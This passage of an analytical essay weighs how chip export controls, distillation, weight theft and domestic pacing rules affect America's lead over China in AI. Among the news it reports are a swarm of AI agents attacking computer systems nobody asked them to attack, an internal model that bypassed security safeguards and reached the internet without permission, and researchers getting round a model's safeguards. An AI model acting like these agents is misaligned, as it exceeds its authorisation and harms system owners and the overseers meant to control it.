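According to Rhodium, strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese compute, from 6 to 12. If American compute is the same either way, China's would have to halve, a loss of 4.4 million H100-equivalents on the Institute for Progress's projection. Ending all rental would remove 2.8 million, and the other 1.6 million would have to come from cutting smuggled and licensed chips. Enforcement can't recover the roughly one million smuggled H100-equivalents already in China, so it would need to stop more than four fifths of new arrivals. That seems optimistic, because the enforcing agency has only 20 officers abroad.

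The 2030 figures depend as much on Chinese chip production as on American policy. Under strict enforcement, the ratio would fall from 12 to 5 only if China's additions between 2027 and 2030 averaged more than a fifth of America's. Huawei's production in 2026 is closer to a fiftieth. Growth that fast would be hard to achieve, though China has met demanding industrial targets before.

If strict controls sped up Chinese chip production that would otherwise have grown slowly, the ratio in the table would be 5 in 2030 under either policy, and it would be higher under strict enforcement in the years before. On Rhodium's numbers, this backfire could cancel the effect of strict controls by 2030 but not reverse it. It might reverse the effect later, because China would be in a stronger position with its own chip industry than if it still rented chips.

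The relevant column depends on when AI research becomes largely automated. If that happens in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think likely, Chinese factories will not have had time to grow, and American enforcement will largely determine the ratio. If it happens in the 2030s, the factories could matter more than any US action against smuggling. Rhodium expects a muddle between the two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

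### From a country's chips to its largest project

A country's total compute is a poor guide to a race between projects if dozens of companies share that compute. In a 2025 essay defending its forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a five-fold advantage. But it expected the largest American project to have only 15% to 20% of the world's compute in 2026–27, while a Chinese national project would have 10% if China put two thirds of its chips into it.

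The general relation is:

project ratio = national ratio × (leader's concentration / follower's concentration)

Concentration is the fraction of a country's compute that its largest project controls. In the example it is 20% to 27% for the United States and 67% for China:

5 × 0.20 / 0.67 ≈ 1.5

5 × 0.27 / 0.67 ≈ 2

So the five-fold advantage shrinks to between 1.5 and 2. If American companies also pooled two thirds of their chips, the advantage would return to 5. If neither side pooled, it could be larger than 5, because the AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's compute at the time and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

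With the same concentrations, strict enforcement in 2027 would give the largest American project 3.6 to 4.8 times the compute of a pooled Chinese one. At Rhodium's lowest ratio for 2030, which is 3, the American project would have 0.9 to 1.2 times as much, or about the same. A chip rule can therefore preserve a clear national advantage without keeping the largest American project ahead of a pooled Chinese one.

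Pooling the chips would be harder than the arithmetic implies, because Chinese companies use several kinds at many sites and the ones they rent are in foreign data centres. One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028 (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

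### From compute to months

China's models are six or seven months behind those of the United States, which is much less than you would expect from the gap in compute alone. On the Institute for Progress's projection, China's compute doubles about every 13 months, so closing a seven-fold gap with the current US level would take 2.8 doublings, or about three years. China's models would be that far behind if the two countries differed only in compute and China needed as much as the United States has now to match its current models.

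The published estimates that give both a ratio and a lead show how loosely the two are connected:

| Estimate | American compute relative to China's | American lead in models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 forecast | 5 | 3–6 months |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 | 6–9 months |
| Parrack | 9 | a few months |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | 16 (training only) | 6.5 months |

The second row comes from Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution. The rows mostly describe the same lead and differ in what they count as compute, so fitting a line through them would not show how many months a higher ratio adds to the lead. Parrack, for instance, compares total AI compute, while the Institute for Progress's figure of 16 covers only the part used for training.

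Estimating the value of a higher ratio requires some account of why the lead is so short. A crude one is that the follower makes progress both through its own research, which depends on compute, and through copying:

monthly change in lead = 1 − 1/√R − c × L

R is the compute ratio, L is the lead in months, and c is the fraction of the lead that the follower closes each month by copying. The leader advances one month per month. The square root is Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. The lead stops changing when it reaches:

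L = (1 − 1/√R) / c

If a ratio of 7 goes with a steady lead of 6.5 months, c is 9.6% a month. Other ratios then lead to:

| Compute ratio | Eventual lead, copying at the present rate | Eventual lead, copying at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 months | 8.8 months |
| 5 | 5.8 months | 11.6 months |
| 7 | 6.5 months | 13.0 months |
| 12 | 7.4 months | 14.9 months |
| 17 | 7.9 months | 15.8 months |

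On this account, raising the compute ratio from 7 to 12 adds only about one month to the lead, and most of that would take about a year to appear. Even with unlimited compute, the lead would not exceed about ten and a half months while copying continued at its present rate. Assuming that research speed grows with the square root of compute has little effect on the result. At a ratio of 12, the lead is 7.0 months if research speed is proportional to compute and 7.8 months if it grows with the fourth root. The result depends more on the assumption that copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap and needs no compute. If copying also takes a lot of compute, chip controls slow both copying and research, and the table understates their effect.

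Some evidence suggests a larger effect. Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses its overseas compute, according to 정. If each model were an equal step forward, a company that took twice as long between models would lose six months of progress a year. But Moonshot may depend more on rented compute than other Chinese developers do, and its releases may not be equal steps. The nine-month lag that Ahmed reported as possible is also above the table's 7.4 months, but it includes the effect of limits on distillation.

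Talent could replace some of the missing compute. The AI Futures Project dismisses this because, in its model of AI research, a thousand times as many top researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold, and it thinks China's talent advantage might reach two- to four-fold at most. But if returns to extra researchers diminish steadily, these figures imply that four times the talent would speed up progress at least 1.9-fold. Under the square-root rule, that would offset about a 3.6-fold disadvantage in compute.

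The lead time that a compute advantage gives will probably change as AI takes over more research. Parrack argues that a compute advantage will then increasingly become an advantage in speed and manpower. A country with nine times the compute can run nine times as many AI researchers, as well as more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. A compute ratio that gives a lead of a month or so today could then give a much longer one, and a shorter lead could also be enough to be decisive. The argument that chip controls could cause a decisive lead therefore depends more on what compute will do once AI can use it to improve itself than on the record since 2022.

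### The case against chip controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that controls push China to build its own chips instead of keeping it dependent on American ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that by late 2025 some strong Chinese models ran on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and developers had begun to train models on them. This progress fits the argument, but the article describes the link between the controls and faster Chinese production as a correlation, and Beijing had reasons to want its own chips regardless of the controls.

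The Institute for Progress replies that China's chipmakers can't meet domestic demand even at their expected peak, so American chips would add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's. It estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, and that sales of H200-class chips would significantly erode this advantage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* supports part of this reply. It finds that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models were trained on Western hardware, but those models date from 2017 to 2024, before much of the recent Chinese expansion.

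Huang's argument also applies much better to chips than to the machines that make them. A government could allow chip sales to China to weaken demand for Huawei's chips and still block sales of the equipment that Huawei's suppliers need. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that weak enforcement would let China make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and that strict controls that also covered equipment and components could delay this to the late 2030s.

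Controls reduce American companies' sales in a very large market, and those sales would help pay for better chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect server trade in the public statistics for 2026 alone. The companies' net loss depends on supply. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer, often an American developer. The January licence conditions suggest that BIS thought supply was tight, since exporters must show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity from American ones. If supply becomes plentiful, American companies will lose more sales because of the controls.

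Critics also point out that four years of controls have not stopped Chinese developers from coming close to American ones. Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot claims Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models. The shortage of chips may have helped Chinese developers. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports the view that export restrictions and tight finance made them concentrate on getting more from each calculation. Hugging Face thinks the shortage encouraged many of the innovations in Chinese open models. But these innovations are public, so American developers can use them too, on far more chips.

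The controls may have widened the gap, even though it is small. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. These figures imply that American companies were buying 6.4 times as much compute. Without the controls, they would have been buying 4 times as much, if spending had stayed the same. In the rough model above, that difference adds only about one month to the lead. The effect could be larger if the controls also reduced Chinese spending, since companies that can't get chips may have little reason to raise more money for them. Chan lists both limited capital and the controls as constraints on Chinese developers.

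Supporters can also reply that the controls have never been tested without loopholes. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 exposed the gap in the rules on overseas chip rental, which makes the model poor evidence of what Chinese developers could do without American chips. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates capabilities that China produces with its own compute, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and other routes. If China's progress depends on American sources, the United States can more easily lengthen a short lead. However, governments have to judge the controls with their loopholes included, and the United States took four years to act on the overseas rental gap.

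Strict controls also don't stop the rest of the world from running Chinese models on American chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. A Chinese developer that releases its weights can win users abroad without supplying the compute. This matters more for an economic lead, which depends on use, than for a research lead.

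Some critics consider the controls mainly a distraction. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written after the Trump administration blocked sales of a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, grants that restrictions may gain time. But it argues that the United States would do more for its lead by keeping foreign talent and investing in education and research. A country can do both, but the time gained through controls is less useful without these other measures.

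China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS filed the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BOFIT notes that China controls many of the raw materials needed to make microchips. If Beijing cut off those materials long enough to slow American chip supply, both countries would have less compute, and the ratio between them could move either way.

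## Restricting the copying of models and methods

In the rough model of compute and copying, halving the rate of copying doubles the eventual lead, while raising the compute ratio from 7 to 12 adds only about a month. A government that wants a longer lead might therefore gain more from preventing copying, if it can, than from restricting chips.

### Routes from leader to follower

Distillation can start on the day the stronger model goes on sale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the researchers had turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. But a distilled model picks up only selected skills from the stronger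 model. Asia Times quotes an April 2026 memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, perhaps before its release. How soon the thief can use it depends mostly on whether they have enough chips and good engineers. The weights don't reveal the training data or the code, so they help less with building the next model.

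Methods also spread through leaks, published papers and staff who change jobs. A paper reaches every rival at once, and even an announcement can help them. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1-mini, although OpenAI had not published its method. New employees know which ideas worked and which failed, but their new employer still has to rebuild the working ones on its own chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that skilled staff still moved between leading companies and between countries. Contracts do little to stop this in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state generally doesn't enforce clauses that bar staff from joining a competitor.

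Open-weight models spread fastest, since anyone can download one within hours. But people can download only what developers choose to release, and in early 2026 these models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

### How copying limits a lead

A follower that can reproduce each of the leader's models is never further behind than the time it needs to get hold of one and copy it, plus an allowance for imperfect copies:

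maximum lead ≈ months until access + months to copy + shortfall of the copy

The shortfall is how many months earlier the leader had a model as good as the copy. The formula doesn't include the leader's speed, because a faster leader will have a larger lead in capability when the copy is ready but the same lead in months.

Suppose weak security lets a foreign intelligence service steal an exact copy of each model a month after training ends, and developers in that country need two more months to put it to work. The original developer's lead over them then can't exceed three months.

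If security is strong enough to prevent theft, followers have to wait for a public release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public could use Fable 5. If distillation then takes five months and the copy is two months behind the original, the limit on the lead is ten and a half months.

With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the leader's models could do tasks at most 1.8 times as long as the follower's under weak security, and 7.5 times as long under strong security. Kokotajlo guessed that a lead in AI might have to be between 0.3 and 3 years long to be decisive. The maximum lead is three months under weak security, just below that range, and ten and a half months under strong security, within it. In this example, security therefore determines whether a decisive lead is possible. The actual lead could be much shorter, because the follower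 also does its own research.

### Theft, and what a thief still lacks

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive lead is less likely than supporters of racing assume, because a state that feared falling behind could catch up by stealing from AI companies. They cite a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months would raise them to level 4 or 5.

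They add that the thief must be skilled enough to use and improve the model, and that AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the American armed forces and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries.

Stolen weights are also less useful to a follower that is short of compute. With a seventh of the leader's chips, it can run only about a seventh as many copies of the model. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a follower that catches up through one theft and copies nothing afterwards advances at 38% of the leader's pace. A year later it is seven and a half months behind. To stay close it would have to keep stealing, and each theft gives the leader another chance to find and fix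 the vulnerability.

This reply is weaker for uses that need few copies. A thief with limited compute might still find vulnerabilities in an enemy's software, for example, and that could be enough to deny the leader military dominance.

### Distillation by Chinese developers

Much of the public evidence on distillation comes from the American companies that Chinese developers have targeted. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

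Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Developers can therefore get access to a public model almost as soon as it is released.

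EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that Anthropic has now attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Either the campaigns grew during the year or Anthropic got better at finding them. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief news summary, reports 151 million exchanges for a single Alibaba operation. It also describes methods that account bans would not stop, such as buying users' transcripts from third parties.

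In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, MeriTalk reports. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The Chinese foreign ministry rejected the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026).

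These counts are evidence of how hard developers tried to copy American models, but not of how much the copying helped them. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis of the American response, supports tougher action but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular developer.

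### Defences and sanctions

Anthropic has made Claude's step-by-step reasoning harder to collect. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a feature that stops users from altering a conversation's history, and stronger separation between old and new models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that distillers were getting 90 to 99 percent less data.

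That probably slows them by less than 90%, because a model is likely to learn more from the first thousand good examples than from the last thousand. Even 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February would be 160,000, slightly more than it attributed to DeepSeek. Distillers can also switch to another company's model, so the slowdown depends heavily on how well the least protected model near the frontier is guarded.

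There is some evidence that defences against distillation are working. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on rented compute could push the release into 2027. This evidence comes from a single anonymous source and concerns only one model. Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, in November, and says it matches models about three to four times its size.

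The American government has so far relied mostly on warnings and shared information. In his memo, Kratsios promised that the government would tell companies about foreign campaigns and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The day before the memo, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require officials to publish a list of attackers and let the president block their property. By mid-October, distillation had not led the Commerce Department to put any Chinese developer on its list of restricted companies. Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would frighten Chinese developers.

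American companies might defend themselves better if they could freely share details of fraudulent accounts, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages this. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government link its response to distillation with chip controls. Anthropic makes the related argument that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so a developer with fewer chips can copy less.

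### Could the lead reach 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the United States has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing, so China does not match a major American advance of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese developers are only a few months behind, partly because they use American models as research tools, and China may gain more from AI by adopting it faster.

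Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first outcome. Chinese developers sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and Anthropic has no sales in China to lose from tighter rules. The company also asks the government to promote exports of American AI.

The company shows no calculation behind its 12 to 24 months, but the rough model of compute and copying offers a check. Suppose the lead is 6.5 months at the end of 2026 and the compute ratio is then 11, a figure Anthropic cites for a world with stronger controls. Two years later the lead would be:

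| Copying after 2026 | Lead at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Present rate | 7 months |
| Half the present rate | 12 months |
| A quarter of the present rate | 16 months |
| None | 23 months |

To reach the bottom of Anthropic's range, the United States would have to halve total copying. Blocking distillation could achieve that alone only if distillation accounts for at least half of the copying, and the American official and the people familiar with Chinese developers disagree on roughly that point. Methods would still reach China through papers, open models and departing staff. Even stopping all copying would leave the United States slightly short of the top of the range.

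A longer lead is possible if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to produce an advantage in algorithms, and this feedback to strengthen as models help build their successors. Sytsma's formula for λT, the effect of a technology gap on itself, assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra research speed after rivals copy its work. If better security raised that share to a half, the λT implied by METR's findings would double from about 0.12 to 0.25. Measures against copying might therefore contribute more to a decisive lead by strengthening this feedback than by directly adding months to the lead.

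### The June 2026 restriction on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 an American government order briefly cut off AI access for far more people than distillers. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government ordered it to bar every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all its customers.

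The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The government was concerned about hacking, not copying. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Keeping Fable 5 from foreigners therefore denied China little in this case.

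A 19-day interruption is also too short to show much about the effect on a lead. A permanent ban would delay a follower's access until somebody stole or leaked the model, which could increase the maximum lead by many months. But it would also end the foreign sales that help pay for American compute and prevent foreign researchers from helping to improve the models. Anthropic, which supports letting the government block unsafe releases, argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

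### Open release

Open release has the opposite effect. If a leading company published the weights and methods of each model as soon as the model was finished, its lead in models would fall to nearly zero. A government could require this to stop one company from dominating the others, and in Gan's model full and immediate publication removes the incentive to race. But foreign rivals could download the same files. An American company six months ahead of both its nearest domestic rival and China would lose both leads, and the United States would keep only the advantage it could gain by running the shared models on more chips.

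The effect of an open model depends on who releases it, because it helps only developers whose own models are weaker. The strongest open models are Chinese. They help smaller companies everywhere catch up, but give Anthropic and OpenAI less to copy. Within China, they can spread what one developer has taken from an American model to all the others. An analysis by a Taiwanese research institute, cited by Just Security, finds that this is already happening through published techniques and open releases, which sanctions on named companies can't easily block.

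Anthropic thinks leading Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. If they do, the gap between them and smaller Chinese companies will probably grow, and American companies behind the frontier will also lose a source of help. Governments can encourage or forbid future releases. The American government could withdraw access to Fable 5, but no government can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A released model therefore stays available to every follower, though it becomes less useful as the frontier advances.

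## Slowing a country's own developers

Unlike chip controls and limits on copying, which slow the follower, domestic safety rules slow the leader. Countries usually adopt safety rules for reasons unrelated to the lead, such as keeping dangerous AI under control. In the simple model of two rivals, these rules lower μ, the expected lead, which makes a decisive lead less likely for the country that adopts them and more likely for its rival. How much the expected lead shrinks depends on which part of the work a rule slows and how much foreign developers rely on copying the companies it covers.

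### What different rules slow down

A government can require tests, outside audits or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), all of which take time. If the requirement applies only before public release, the company can keep using its new model for research while it waits. Its public lead shrinks, but rivals also wait longer for a model they can distil. Under the earlier formula for the maximum lead, three months of testing before release would raise the limit on the company's private lead by three months. A rule that also covers training and internal use avoids this side effect because it slows the research too.

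Other rules limit how much compute a company can use for research. If the limit is the same percentage for every company, those with more compute keep their advantage over domestic rivals, but the country as a whole loses ground to foreign ones.

Speed limits restrict progress more directly. A cap on capability holds the leading company in place until others reach it, so it closes the gaps between domestic companies. Requiring companies to wait before using a new model to help build its successor probably doesn't change their ranking. But it weakens the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, and that loop produced most of the extreme gaps in Sytsma's simulations.

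### Four ways to pace American companies

In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A week later, in August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the United States could adopt on its own.

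The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave none for training. Companies could partly get around this by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

The second option sets minimum shares for how companies use their compute, perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, so the regulator would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that hid capability research in the 25% would fund all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or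 train on their customers' data, since either could let compute spent on customers contribute to the companies' own research.

That leaves 5% for private research on capabilities. If the United States has seven times China's compute, 5% of the American total equals 35% of the Chinese total. Chinese companies that spent half their compute on capabilities, the share Gan assumes for companies in a race, would devote more compute to this research than all the American companies together. They could also use any useful results from the published safety work, which the AI Futures Project treats as equivalent to another 5%. The United States probably could not keep such a rule for long unless China had a similar one.

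Under the third option, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The public would then get each model before the company could use it to build the next. But nine months is longer than the American lead. A Chinese developer six and a half months behind could use its newest model for research, and that model would be better than anything an American company was allowed to use. With a wait of two to three months, American researchers would still have the better tools by about four months. (The margin is larger if American companies finish models long before releasing them.)

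The fourth option caps risk instead of speed. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company's work is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that risk to stay below a limit. The group's example limit is 1% a month for each of three companies. It guesses that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months, over which the total risk would reach 42%. That is close to its target of 40% and well below the 75% it expects with no rules. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, though, the same limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and meeting the target would require a monthly limit below 0.6%.

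A risk cap could reduce the lead less than the other options because a company could go faster whenever it had good evidence of safety, but it also depends most on the assessors' judgement. The AI Futures Project recommends working through the options roughly in order from easiest to hardest, choosing only one of the second and third. Its members agree on starting to pace aggressively once AI fully automates software engineering, but disagree about whether to do so now. Their median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030.

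### How long the United States could wait

China might respond with similar rules. The AI Futures Project estimates that if it didn't, China would take about a year to catch up with American companies that had stopped completely, although their raw lead is only four to eight months. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and a halt would stop the supply of new ones. A six-month lead that takes a year to close implies that Chinese developers, without new American work to copy, would advance at half the pace American companies had kept before the halt.

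The rough model of compute and copying gives a similar answer. When American progress is zero, the lead changes each month by:

−1/√R − c × L

With a compute ratio (R) of 7, a lead (L) of 6.5 months and copying (c) at 9.6% a month, China catches up in about 10 months if it continues to copy what American companies have already built. If it could copy nothing, it would need 17 months, so a year is a reasonable estimate.

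A slowdown reduces the lead less than a halt does. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would give up six months of progress, but in the model their lead would fall by only 3.6 months, to 2.9 months, because the follower gains less from copying as the gap shrinks. After they returned to full speed, they would regain half of the lost lead in about seven months, because the lead moves back towards the level that compute and copying determine.

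A temporary slowdown matters most for a decisive lead if AI takes over AI research before the country has recovered its lead. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The United States would need to know how close China was, but the best Chinese models may be private.

### Could pacing lengthen the lead?

The AI Futures Project also suggests that the United States might have a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI if its developers advance more slowly while rushing to improve their security. American companies can't yet keep out the intelligence services of a major state, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. The group gives no calculation to support its suggestion.

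We can test this with the rough model. Suppose superhuman AI is 12 months of full-speed American progress away, and companies can halve the rate of copying with six months of security work. The table shows the American lead when superhuman AI arrives, in months of full-speed progress.

| American pace | Copying stays at the present rate | Copying halves after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6.5 | 8.1 |
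| Six-month pause, then full speed | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Half speed throughout | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The best result comes from racing and improving security at the same time. A pause helps only if the security work would not otherwise get done, for instance because the same engineers are busy training models. Even then the gain is small, from 6.5 months to 6.8.

The argument gets stronger if the main danger is outright theft. In the earlier example of weak security, a rival that stole each finished model was never more than three months behind. Suppose a six-month pause prevented such a theft but did nothing about other copying, which gives a lead of 5.1 months. The pause would then raise the average lead if the probability of theft without it was above:

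(6.5 − 5.1) / (6.5 − 3) = 40%

That probability is plausible for the most valuable software in the world, but if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about quick fixes, six months is too little time to prevent the theft.

An early pause followed by a sprint is much better for a country's lead than developing at half speed throughout, because the country has time to rebuild its margin. But the AI Futures Project wants most of the slowing to come late, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. A country that followed this advice would end up with a smaller lead than if it had paused early.

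### Amodei's proposals and the White House accord

In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing down because AI is speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He expects that coordinated pacing need not make companies lose their commercial advantage or the United States its lead, though some forms of coordination between companies would need government support to be legal.

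Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns this into an outline for a law. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, summarises the five parts of the proposal, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

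- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally;
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training as well as release;
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help improve the next one;
- capability thresholds that a company may cross only if its safety and security have kept up.

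Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of models separated us from AI that nobody could stop, the waits would add only 84 days.

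The delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would speed up research by 10%, a 14-day wait would delay progress by a little over one day and a 90-day wait by eight. If it would double the speed of research, the delays would be seven days and 45. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when its AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when a lead is most likely to keep widening. If recursive self-improvement turned out to be weak, a waiting period would do little harm to the American lead.

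The voluntary White House accord that Gan modelled sets no limits on speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September and that it covers controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories left open whether Congress should later write it into law, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an agreement should hardly change the American lead over China.

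### Pauses that companies chose themselves

OpenAI had already paused twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

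Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

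Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that slowing down hurts their competitive position. Amodei calls six weeks a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In early August Anthropic led OpenAI by about three weeks on Epoch's index, so it could easily lose first place if it delayed by six weeks.

Public test scores can't show whether rivals gained on the companies that paused. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the index, OpenAI's 11 days of pauses in September correspond to 0.4 points and Anthropic's six-week delay to 1.6. Both are much smaller than the 90% interval for a single model's score, which was almost five points wide for Kimi K3. Anthropic's delay was also still under way in early December, and its effect would appear only when the delayed model came out. The two companies' pauses may partly offset each other in the competition between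 them, but not in their competition with Google or Chinese developers.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors didn't treat the delay as a serious setback. This is weak evidence about the lead, because investors may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents or expected competitors to slow down too.

The delay may set Anthropic back by more or less than six weeks. The company can keep improving its existing models while it waits, so it doesn't lose all its research time. But people who have moved to safety work indefinitely won't return to capability research when pretraining starts.

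### Should one company stop first?

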